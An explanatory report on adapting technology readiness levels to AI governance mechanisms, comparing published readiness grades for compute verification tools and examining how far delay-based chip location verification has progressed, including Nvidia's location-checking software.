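# Technology Readiness Scales Applied to AI Governance Mechanisms

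## What is a technology readiness scale, and what is it being used to grade?

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale of how far a technology has come from an idea to a working system in regular use. At TRL 1, someone has observed and reported the basic principles, and by TRL 9 the finished system has worked in actual operation. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, developed the scale for spacecraft, and defence ministries, research funders and companies later adopted it.

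Since 2024, AI governance researchers have borrowed the scale, or made shorter ones like it, to grade governance mechanisms, which are technical or institutional means of monitoring, verifying or enforcing a rule on AI. An export rule that bars advanced chips from a country, or an agreement that caps the size of training runs, depends on someone being able to check compliance, and many of the proposed checks are still designs or laboratory prototypes. Researchers use readiness grades, whether TRL numbers or words such as "High" or "near-term", to estimate how far along each mechanism is.

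### From spacecraft to a general standard

In 1969, NASA's space station planners suggested reviewing whether the technology they needed was ready. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the scale to that suggestion, and further back to the flight readiness review, the routine check that a vehicle is fit to take off. Stanley Sadin of NASA headquarters turned the idea into a set of levels in the 1970s. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, dates the levels to 1974. According to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), there were seven, and NASA did not formally define them until 1989.

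The levels were meant to help NASA move new technology from its research projects into later missions, whose managers too often failed to adopt it. When NASA's management compared successful transfers with failed ones, it found that in the successful cases the research team had brought its work close to flight readiness. A shared scale let researchers and mission managers specify how close a technology was. The required level depended on the type of hardware. According to Héder, electronic circuitry could join a mission at level 5 of the original seven, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed level 6 and preferably 7.

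John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s, as he confirms in *From NASA to Startups*, an interview for the podcast Lab to Market Leadership. His 1995 white paper described all nine levels, with an example and a rough indication of cost for each.

The scale reached the US Department of Defense through GAO, which applied it to weapons programmes in a 1999 report and recommended that the department adopt it. The European Space Agency adopted it in the mid-2000s. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own definitions in *Space systems* (2013) and confirmed that standard after a review that ended in February 2026. From 2014 the European Union included TRLs in Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, for fields as different as nanotechnology and energy.

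Héder criticises this last step. Space and weapons agencies had written guides to what each level requires in their own fields, but the EU mostly applied the scale without any. He argues that the scale lost precision as it spread. AI governance is even less like spacecraft engineering, so the original definitions are worth examining closely before anyone applies them to it.

### The nine levels

References to space have been removed, but the wording has otherwise changed little since *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) set it out. The table below shortens the definitions and includes the evidence that GAO lists for hardware and for software. A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of parts on a bench, built to test whether they work together.

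| TRL | Definition | Evidence for hardware | Evidence for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Published research on the underlying principles, with author, place and date | Research articles, white papers, perhaps an early laboratory model |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Publications that outline an application and analyse the concept | Analytic studies, small pieces of code, comparisons of rival technologies |
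| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Laboratory measurements set against the analytical predictions | Algorithms running on a stand-in processor; laboratory results for critical properties |
| 4 | Component or breadboard validated in a laboratory | Breadboard test results, with an estimate of how they differ from the goals for the full system | A stand-alone prototype that solves a synthetic full-scale problem or handles fully representative data |
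| 5 | Component or breadboard validated in a relevant environment | Results from a breadboard joined to supporting elements under simulated operating conditions, and an account of how those conditions differ from real ones | A system architecture with critical performance requirements, an analysis behind the choice of processor, and a plan for a simulation laboratory |
| 6 | System model or prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype close to the final one in performance, weight and volume; the problems met and those still open | Tests of a near-final package, including its data and security interfaces; measurements of throughput, scalability and reliability |
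| 7 | System prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | Results from the real setting, the testers' identity, and plans for resolving problems | Critical properties measured against requirements in the real setting |
| 8 | Actual system completed and qualified by test | Tests of the final configuration across the expected range of conditions | Published documentation, a schedule for updated builds, measured reserves of computing resources |
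| 9 | Actual system proven in successful operations | Operational test and evaluation reports | Production records that confirm operational success |

As the technology readiness level (TRL) rises, the tested item becomes more complete, going from a concept to loose components, a breadboard, a prototype and the final product, and the test conditions become more like real use. These changes do not always happen together. Between TRL 5 and TRL 6, a prototype replaces the breadboard while the environment stays "relevant". The main change between TRL 6 and TRL 7 is that the test moves to the real setting, though the prototype also becomes more like the final system.

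Mankins writes that a new solar-cell material reaches TRL 5 when engineers build it into an actual array, connect the array to power supplies and a supporting structure, and test the assembly in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. He counts the small rover of the Mars Pathfinder mission as a TRL 7 demonstration for later rovers of the same design, because it was a working prototype, at or near full scale, in the place where those rovers would operate.

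ISO applies the whole scale, from 1 to 9, to both single components and entire systems. A finished component can therefore be at TRL 9 inside a device that has never left the laboratory. Under the ISO rules, however, an integrated system never ranks above any of its parts.

The steps are also unequal in size. Mankins expected TRL 4 to cost several times as much as TRL 3, TRL 5 to cost several times as much as TRL 4, and TRL 8 typically to cost the most. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who looked back over the company's projects in 2008 and found that most reached TRL 6 before Boeing had committed a tenth of the total funds. ISO cautions that a level does not indicate how much effort is needed to reach the next one. The scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the levels but does not space them equally, so TRL 6 is not "twice as ready" as TRL 3 and an average of several levels has no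 fixed meaning.

### The relevant environment

TRL 5 and TRL 6 both require testing in a "relevant environment". GAO defines this as a test environment that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real operation. ISO defines it as the smallest part of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the critical functions. Under either definition, a tester may leave out conditions that pose no threat to the technology but must include those that could make it fail.

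Sometimes there is very little choice about where to test. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through a spray of liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together, and that combination can only be tested in space, so even TRL 6 requires a flight. A laboratory environment is much less demanding. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, tells applicants in its definitions that a laboratory test shows the underlying principle and takes no account of the conditions of use.

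The stresses on a spacecraft are physical, and ISO's examples include radiation, heat, vibration and dust. A governance mechanism has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, because the party under scrutiny may own the device, keep it in its own building and want it to give a false report. GAO's guide includes such threats in its conditions of use for information technology, which cover the nature of the cyber adversary, the methods of attack and how trust is established. It also lists jammers among the physical threats.

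For AI governance, this means that a trial with a cooperative owner does not take place in a relevant environment, however realistic the data centre. A grader also has to say which class of opponent the tests represented. Such a class, defined by its resources and access, is usually called an adversary tier. A device that holds up well against a smuggling ring may fail quickly against a state intelligence service.

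### How reviewers assign a level

A technology readiness assessment is the formal review that produces a technology readiness level (TRL). In its guide, written with help from more than 180 experts, GAO recommends starting with a plan and a team of three to five specialists. When the result will inform a major decision, the specialists should come from outside the programme and sign statements of independence.

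The team then decides which technologies are critical. A technology qualifies if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements within the planned cost and schedule. The programme manager or developer usually breaks the system down into parts and asks two sets of questions about each. The technical questions are whether the part has been modified and whether it must perform beyond what it has shown so far. The programme questions are whether the part directly affects a required function and whether a poor understanding of it could upset cost or schedule. A part with a "yes" in each set goes on the initial list, which the review team confirms or amends.

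A readiness assessment grades only the technologies listed as critical, so omitting some can distort the overall result. In 2015 the US Navy assessed its $126 billion programme of 12 Columbia-class submarines. GAO found that the Navy had failed to identify several technologies as critical and had therefore understated to Congress the programme's technical risk.

For each technology on the list, the reviewers derive a relevant environment from the features of real operation that put the technology at risk. Before looking at the evidence, they also agree on what will count as proof: how many tests are needed, whether an expert has to watch them in person, and how to measure success. The evidence consists of test reports, schematics and requirement documents. The reviewers also interview the people who ran the tests to check that the tested item and the test conditions were acceptable.

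The team assigns a level if there is enough evidence and asks for more if there is not. In rare cases, it concludes that it cannot assign a level because the tests were too unlike real use. When a programme has grouped many technologies, the group takes the level of its least mature member. The final report cites the evidence for each rating and records any dissent, with the arguments on both sides.

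Many grades come from much less rigorous assessments. GAO itself accepts self-assessment when developers only want to track their own progress. EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, says that the levels in EU-funded projects are self-declared and may differ between sectors. NASA has also had to tighten its practice. Slides from NASA (2023) list a 2019 GAO report, which noted the agency's plan to clarify its guidance, and a best-practices guide that NASA issued in 2020. A reader therefore cannot tell from the number alone whether a grade rests on test reports or on a team's opinion of its own project.

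### A level holds for a stated use

A TRL describes a technology in a particular application, so the level may drop when the technology is put to a new use. ISO allows a downgrade whenever an element moves to a different system, unless the new system is demonstrably no more demanding than the old one. Mankins makes the same point with the example of a new engine for a launch vehicle that is already flying. The engine is not at TRL 9 just because the vehicle is, and has to start again at whatever level its own tests support.

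Critical technologies are easy to overlook when they are familiar. The US Army began developing an artillery system called Crusader in 1994 and, according to GAO, later failed to identify all of its critical technologies. The Defense Department thought one reason was the Army's long experience with some of those technologies.

A technology's level can also fall while its use stays the same. ISO mentions obsolete components and the closure of an organisation whose staff had unique skills. Héder adds the example of SHA-1, a hash function that computes a short fingerprint of a message so that a recipient can detect changes. When it appeared in the 1990s, even rich states could not carry out an attack that finds two messages with the same fingerprint. By 2015 the attack cost around $100,000 in rented computing, although SHA-1 itself had not changed. Héder concludes that a TRL for an information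 technology is meaningless without an environment and a date, so a useful statement must say at least that "technology X is at TRL 8 in environment Y at date D". For a governance mechanism, the description of the environment should include the adversary tier.

### The mechanisms under review

Four mechanisms recur in the debate over AI governance. All involve a prover, who must show that it complies, and a verifier, who checks. Most also rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, state or activity.

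**Chip location verification** checks where an AI chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken puts an upper limit on the distance between them. This could help show whether a chip has left the country its exporter declared as its destination.

**Training attestation** is verifiable evidence that a developer trained a model as it declares, for example on certain data or within a certain amount of computation. In one family of designs, the developer saves copies of the model during training. A verifier later repeats a sample of the training steps and compares the results with the saved copies.

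A **secure enclave**, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. The host system cannot read or change the code and data inside it. Chip makers already sell processors with this feature, mainly to customers who want to run confidential work on other people's machines. In AI governance, an enclave could run an agreed check on a model and sign the result without revealing the model to the verifier.

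**FlexHEG**, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal to place a secure processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI chip. The processor would monitor the chip's work and could enforce rules on it, such as a limit on the size of a training run. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would react, for instance by erasing the secret keys the device needs to sign anything.

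### Why a policymaker wants a grade

A legislator considering whether to require chip location verification needs to know whether a working device exists, whether one could be built with more development, or whether the idea has only appeared in papers. This is hard to find out without a common vocabulary, because each developer describes its progress in its own terms.

Climate policy offers a precedent. In 2010 GAO examined technologies for cutting carbon dioxide emissions from coal power plants, which then produced about half of US electricity. The Department of Energy had no standard benchmarks or terms for the maturity of these technologies. GAO concluded that this limited Congress's oversight of the department's spending and made it harder for policymakers considering climate rules to judge what the technologies could do.

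When a technology is graded too immature for product development, GAO gives a programme manager three choices: switch to a mature alternative, talk to the user about changing the requirement, or keep developing the technology. In AI policy, a government could similarly rely on inspectors for the time being, write a rule that existing tools can check, or pay for further development and postpone the rule. GAO's studies link the early adoption of immature technology to higher costs and delays, which is a reason to choose before a law fixes a date.

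US law already bars a major defence programme from entering full development until the responsible official certifies, based on an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment, which is roughly TRL 6. A legislature could set a similar condition for an AI rule, so that a duty to verify takes effect only after independent reviewers have seen the verification mechanism withstand a named class of adversary.

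## Which readiness scales have AI governance researchers used?

Between August 2024 and September 2026, researchers published at least six sets of readiness grades for AI governance. None comes from a formal technology readiness assessment. The graders mostly read the literature, sometimes consulted experts, and then used their own judgement. They graded very different things, from the parts of a single device to whole treaties.

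"Readiness" has other meanings in AI policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a "governance readiness" index that rates how well countries have prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Engineers have also adapted TRLs to AI products. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on assigning such levels automatically, cites a ten-level version for machine learning that lets a project return to an earlier level, and a nine-level version for AI in medicine. Neither the index nor the product scales grade methods of checking compliance with rules.

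### TRL numbers as a development target

The earliest of the six sets appeared in August 2024 in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The memo called on funders and engineers to develop FlexHEG. The design has four layers: the secure processor, the connections that carry information to it about the AI chip's work, the means of detecting tampering and disabling the chip, and an independent power source.

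Each layer contains mechanisms such as a mesh that detects a break in the casing, or a charge of nanothermite that permanently disables the chip. The text colour shows each mechanism's maturity: red for TRL 2, orange for TRL 3, yellow for TRL 4, purple for TRL 5 and blue for TRL 6. The aim was to bring all of them to TRL 7 or above, with convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

This is the only one of the six sets that gives single TRL numbers. For definitions, the memo only links to a British research council's guidance for grant applicants, and it offers no evidence for any of the colours, so they are hard to verify. One design requirement is that nobody can bypass the device's checks without ruining it, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. Under the standard definitions, a tamper sensor at TRL 5 or 6 would need to have survived tests that simulate such an attack. The mesh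 is of a type familiar from FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, but a good record in that equipment would not carry over to an AI chip without new tests.

For the memo's purpose this may not matter much. A funder choosing between components mainly needs to know which ones lag behind.

### High, Medium and Low

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists ways countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. It rates the feasibility of each as High, Medium or Low, and gives a range of years for designing and implementing it. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, compiled the list after reading earlier proposals and talking to experts.

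Eight months later, Scher and two colleagues at the institute used the same three words to grade something slightly different, the "technological readiness" of 35 measures that could help governments halt dangerous AI development (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*).

| Grade | Feasibility, as Scher and Thiergart define it | Technological readiness, as Barnett and colleagues define it |
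|---|---|---|
| High | No major technological hurdles known | No technological hurdles |
| Medium | Some innovation needed, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year | Significant effort needed for real-world implementation |
| Low | A very difficult technological project, or one that is particularly intractable politically | No functional prototype; important aspects still undefined |

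The 2024 definition of Medium is based on the work that remains, whereas a TRL is based on what tests have already shown. For example, a sensor that nobody has built, but that a hundred engineers could finish in a year, has Medium feasibility under the 2024 definitions. Its readiness is probably Low under the 2025 definitions, because there is no prototype.

The ranges of years distinguish mechanisms that have the same rating. Scher and Thiergart rated both satellite imagery and tamper-evident chips, which show signs of any attempt to interfere with them, as High. They gave a range of less than a year for the imagery and one to five years for the chips. Some versions of these chips would have to replace the ones now in use, and a new chip takes a long time to make up a significant share of the world's computing power.

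Scher and Thiergart's estimates all assume that governments everywhere would respond to AI as the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many mechanisms would take thousands of people to implement, which they treat as easy once the political will and the technology exist. They call these assumptions very optimistic, describe the ratings as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. An estimate of "1–3 years" is how long the job would take if governments treated it as an emergency, not a forecast of how long it will take.

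They assume a much stronger opponent, namely the most capable states, with physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on cheating. A good verification system would make a violation far harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. It is less clear how far this assumption influenced each rating. Chip identity verification is rated High, yet they concede in a note beside the rating that nobody knows how well existing versions would resist an adversary and that new chips might be necessary.

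The 2024 version of Low also covers both very hard engineering and political deadlock, so a government that sees a Low cannot tell whether to pay for research or start negotiating. Barnett and colleagues took politics out of the grade. They recorded separately whether each of five plans for a halt requires a measure, may require it or would merely benefit from it. They rated 15 of their 35 measures High, 12 Medium and 8 Low, and concluded that most of the plans rely on measures with low readiness. They too called their assessments preliminary best estimates.

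The Low grade corresponds fairly well to TRL 1 to TRL 3, since the first working breadboard appears at TRL 4. The Medium grade is much wider and could cover anything from about TRL 4 to TRL 8. Both a rough assembly on a laboratory bench and a nearly finished product that has yet to pass its final tests need significant effort before anyone can use them.

### Grading an agreement instead of a device

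*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, grades agreements rather than devices. This more directly addresses what diplomats usually want to know, which is whether a proposed treaty is verifiable. The report distinguishes five families of agreement: transferring knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies and regulating AI. For examples from each family, it judges whether states could verify the agreement today and whether they could after "five years of serious effort".

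For pooling resources towards an international goal, the answer is "yes" both today and after five years. The same is true of sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks, if the sending state can tolerate the danger of misuse. The answers for regulation vary more. For rules on computations in data centres, the answer changes from "no" today to "yes" after five years, while for rules on AI-enabled weapons it changes only from "very limited" to "limited". For a system that detects and responds to computational emergencies, it changes from "no" to "maybe".

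Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold if technology and politics changed. They assumed that developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work in detail. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work under easier conditions.

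The five-year column nevertheless depends on the generous condition that governments make the effort. In one scheme for data centres that Harack and colleagues describe, states would develop and install special-purpose verification hardware. They would also build a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run checks without revealing secrets. The "yes", like Scher and Thiergart's ranges of years, depends on a political decision that nobody has yet taken.

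Grading whole agreements is useful because states can combine several weak methods, such as satellite images, inspections and cryptographic checks, and the combination may be good enough even if no single method is. But it loses detail. A "no" for data centre rules does not identify the missing part, so an engineer learns little from it without the analysis behind it. The grades also do not necessarily reflect the views of all the report's 27 authors. According to a note at the front, being an author does not imply agreement with every claim.

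### Four tiers with TRL numbers attached

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) provides the closest link between verbal readiness labels and TRLs. It sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers and assigns each tier a range of TRLs. Seven monitor the use of computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The mechanisms range from cloud companies' billing records to off-switches inside chips.

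| Tier | TRL band | Ansari's definition | Standard definitions in the same band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | From a system prototype demonstrated in the real setting to a finished system proven in use |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineering effort needed, but no fundamental research | From a breadboard validated in a laboratory to a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment |
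| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but no working prototypes | From a formulated application to a laboratory proof of concept |
| Speculative | 1 | Conceptual proposal without a clear path to implementation | Basic principles observed and reported |

The wording and the TRL numbers match least well in the top tier. "Functional prototype" could describe either a laboratory breadboard at TRL 4 or a prototype tested in the real setting at TRL 7. A device that runs on a bench is therefore "currently deployable" by Ansari's wording but "near-term" by the TRL band. The other definitions do not resolve this, because a working prototype rules out "requires R&D", and the definition of "near-term" describes the type of work remaining without mentioning prototypes.

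The bottom tier also fits the standard scale only loosely. Ansari considers only one mechanism speculative in every form, a scheme that requires several parties to sign cryptographically before a large training run can start. Nobody has built a prototype, but several groups of researchers have described the application, which is enough for TRL 2 on the standard scale.

Grouping TRL 7 with TRL 9 also hides the step to TRL 8, which is typically the most expensive. A legislator who hears that a mechanism is "currently deployable" could easily assume that someone has already paid for that step.

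Ansari graded readiness from the literature using two rules. A grade reflects the most advanced state that public sources document, and where sources disagree about readiness, the more conservative assessment applies. The rules are compatible when all sources describe the same device at the same time, but they conflict when one source reports a working version and another, perhaps older, source reports that none exists.

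Each rule seems to have determined some of the grades. The H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA, already contains counters that track its operations, yet Barnett and colleagues graded on-chip mechanisms Low, and Ansari put on-chip metering under "requires R&D". For physical inspections, Barnett and colleagues saw no technological hurdles while another group thought some further research necessary, and Ansari chose the more favourable grade, "currently deployable". Caution about the counters is reasonable because they are accessible through the chip's firmware and were designed for debugging, but that is a judgement about the adversary, which neither rule covers. The sets of grades are also not independent, because Ansari used the quick estimates of Barnett and colleagues as evidence.

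Nine of the 20 mechanisms appear in two tiers. Some of these splits depend on the adversary. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work is rated deployable where customers cooperate, but near-term where they disguise their work. Another split is between engineering and politics. Disabling chips remotely "requires R&D" as a technology, but is "speculative" as something states would accept.

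Ansari acknowledges that the grades are one author's reading of published work, made without formally consulting experts or an independent readiness review, and that secret or proprietary projects may be further along.

### The mismatch with treaties

Ansari also rated how well each mechanism suits four settings: domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty with a verification body, and self-regulation by industry. The main finding, from comparing these ratings with the tiers, is that domestic regulators can do a lot with what cloud companies already record and control, but a treaty would need on-chip metering, training attestation, FlexHEG and off-switches built into chips, all of which "require R&D".

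Governments may lose the ability to require on-chip mechanisms before the mechanisms are ready. Ansari relies on an earlier estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Governments can require them only while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. That leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. Ansari advises legislators to fund the research now and not to pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

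Some of the mechanisms a treaty needs are more mature. Ansari also gives high marks for treaty use to chip registries, power monitoring, physical inspections and controls on the chipmaking supply chain, and places all of these in the upper two tiers. These measures help a verifier count chips and find data centres. The immature mechanisms are largely those that would show what the chips are computing, or stop them. On this evidence, a treaty that caps the number of chips a country holds is much closer to being verifiable than one that caps the size of training runs. Harack and colleagues' "no" for data centre computations today supports the same conclusion.

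Part of the gap arises because treaty mechanisms must withstand attacks by states. A state can take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory, which a company trying to avoid licence fees is unlikely to do. Ansari accepts less than perfect protection, provided that companies and well-funded groups find cheating more expensive than complying, and that attacks by states leave traces that inspectors can find later, as in the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A prototype that meets this standard would be easier to build than a tamper-proof one, so a mechanism's grade depends on which standard the grader uses.

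### The same tiers, redefined

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper the same author published in September, grades 20 mechanisms that apply at inference, when a trained model runs to produce answers. They include usage records, output filters and rate limits. The definitions in its four-tier scale differ from those in the earlier paper, although it describes the two scales as identical. It replaces the TRL bands with years, roughly two to three for "near-term" and five to ten for "requires R&D".

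"Currently deployable" now requires a commercial "technical substrate" in production at a major provider. The tier is stricter than before because a prototype is no longer enough. But it is also looser, because it rates only the technology on which someone could build a governance mechanism and, as Ansari stresses, not the finished mechanism. ISO never ranks a system above its least mature part, whereas here a mechanism can get its grade from one mature part.

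Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms reach the top tier, partly because of how Ansari selected them. From 27 candidates, Ansari kept only those with both an academic source and evidence from a vendor, either a product feature or a documented lack of one. Ansari dropped some research-stage ideas and merged others into broader entries, so several of the least mature candidates are not among the 20.

The paper's main advance is to assess readiness against particular adversaries. Ansari checked every mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer of a model, the company that deploys it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and 17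 are plainly inadequate. Output filtering, for example, is "currently deployable" but fails against a moderately skilled person who retrains the model. The headline figure of 15 therefore holds only where the deploying company cooperates and users are not too capable.

Ansari also tested whether somebody else would assign the same grades. An engineer from outside the field graded seven of the mechanisms without seeing the author's ratings. The two agreed on five (71%) and differed by one step on the other two, with the engineer more cautious both times. Chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement because "currently deployable" was such a common grade. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is about 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A weighted version, which penalises small disagreements less and which Ansari had committed to in advance, gives 0.74. With only seven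 mechanisms, a single changed rating would move the weighted score by roughly 0.13.

The two disagreements are more informative than the statistic. In both, the raters knew the same facts but disagreed about what they were grading. One disagreement concerned a mechanism that uses cryptographic signatures to record an AI system's reasoning and use of software tools. The author called it deployable because two of four vendors already sign parts of this record, while the outsider wanted to see the whole chain in production. The other concerned monitoring a model's written reasoning. Vendors expose that reasoning, but nobody can yet be sure that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

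### Listing unsolved problems

Some researchers list what remains to be done instead of assigning grades. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle show compliance by itself. One layer uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work.

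Baker and colleagues list 11 open problems for the three technical layers and label them as hardware, computer science or organisational problems. Many specify what the researcher starts with and what they must achieve. For network taps, the researcher has the data that passed between a cluster's chips and must verify that the cluster ran only the workload its owner declared. For chips, the researcher has a scan of the physical layout and the design code and must check that they match. The list also includes calls for funding, pilot programmes and red teaming, in which testers act as cheaters.

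A well-posed problem is more useful to an engineer than a grade of Low, because it describes what a solution would have to do. Under GAO's guide, reviewers settle the criteria for success before they look at the evidence, and a well-posed problem supplies some of those criteria. Stating the problem also avoids a false impression of steady progress, since a layer may be nearly complete and still fail because of one unsolved problem.

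However, the list is hard to use for choosing between mechanisms. It includes four problems for on-chip features and three for network taps, but the problems differ in size, so the taps are not necessarily closer to completion. Baker and colleagues say only in general terms which layers could be ready first. They consider the layers that rely on people the most readily available, and expect states to be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

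Other researchers have begun to use this framework to place their own work. Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals, which include confirming that declared computations happened as claimed (1A) and accounting for all use of known data centres (2A). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a network tap design as a contribution to 1A and 2A. In the 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo reports that it is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA chips. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in such devices, describes progress in the field along two axes, robustness and precision, which a single readiness level would merge.

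According to the same post, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded red team attacks verification mechanisms on working servers. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. The results could show whether someone has solved a listed problem, and would also give a readiness reviewer the hostile-environment evidence that TRL 5 and TRL 6 require.

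## What level has chip location verification reached?

Companies already sell chip location verification, and Congress is considering a law that could require it for exported AI chips. Public evidence supports about TRL 4 for catching resellers who smuggle chips, but only TRL 2 for verifying that a state is complying with a treaty, since the state may try to steal the chips' keys. The two uses get different grades even if they run the same code, because they face different opponents.

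### How the delay-based method works

The owner of a chip can falsify most kinds of location data. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne (2024) cite an attack that fed false signals to a GPS receiver and cost about $200 to develop. GPS also works badly inside data centres. They recommend timing the chip's signed replies to a server at a known place, called a landmark. The server sends a new random number each time, so the owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, so no other machine can answer for the chip. The server checks the signature, then converts the round-trip time into the chip's maximum distance from the landmark.

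Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 ms therefore puts the chip within 500 km of the server. Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, which gives a limit of 750 km.

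Every additional millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit, whether it comes from a detour, a congested network or the chip's signing time, so delay can only make the chip look farther away. An owner in Shanghai gains nothing by routing messages through a computer in Tokyo, because the challenge still has to reach the chip in Shanghai and the signature has to come back. A slow reply leaves open the possibility that a chip is in a forbidden country but does not prove it.

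The idea is much older than AI chip controls. According to *D-GATE* (2023), a paper on restricting where data can be used, researchers analysed ways to locate computers from network delays in 2001, and later work combined such measurements with secure hardware.

### Landmarks, borders and cost

Brass and Aarne recommend starting with showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, which is easier than finding it anywhere in the world. Their example uses a landmark in Osaka and a chip registered in Japan. If the chip is in Tokyo, measured network delays give a one-way time of 4.665 ms, which places it within 933 km of the landmark and rules out China. If a reseller has moved it to Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms and the limit rises to 4,848 km, so the verifier can no longer rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

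How quickly a chip must respond depends on how near the border is. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a chip in Gdańsk would have to answer a local landmark within 1 ms to show that it was not in Kaliningrad. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a chip in Seoul would have 6 ms to show that it was not in Qingdao.

Real networks often send traffic on long detours. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Honest owners may therefore fail the test, especially if the verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Based on their own ping experiments, Brass and Aarne suspected that this stricter version might fail to clear a correctly located chip more than half the time.

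They estimated that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world. A few per continent would be enough in places far from restricted countries, while parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each major city or subregion. Each server would cost roughly $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. They estimated that building the system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million in total.

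*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a much higher figure of up to $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks. It cites Brass and Aarne (2024) for these numbers, but that paper does not contain the annual figure. Either sum is small for a large chip company, so cost is unlikely to be holding the method back.

### What developers have built

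Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a working prototype for NVIDIA's H100 chip. They call it "rudimentary" and give no figures for its accuracy.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a certificate for rented GPUs that includes a rough location check. The check draws a circle around each landmark and rejects any claimed location outside the area where the circles overlap. In a test with 169 responding measurement points, one reported a reply that was physically impossible for its registered location because its operator had recorded the wrong one. The software looked for the location that agreed with the most measurements and discarded that point. In an enforcement system, such an error could make an honest owner appear to be smuggling chips.

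Nvidia has come closest to a product. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), the company had built and privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The update uses the chip's confidential computing features, which also provide its secure enclave. According to PC Gamer's summary of the Reuters report, the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

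On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which is apparently the same software. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the wider compliance overhaul is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

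Nvidia's announcement does not describe how the tool determines location or give error rates. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines data from the servers with communication delays. Other companies are entering the market too. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls*, a sales page, offers demonstrations of a service for detecting smuggled chips.

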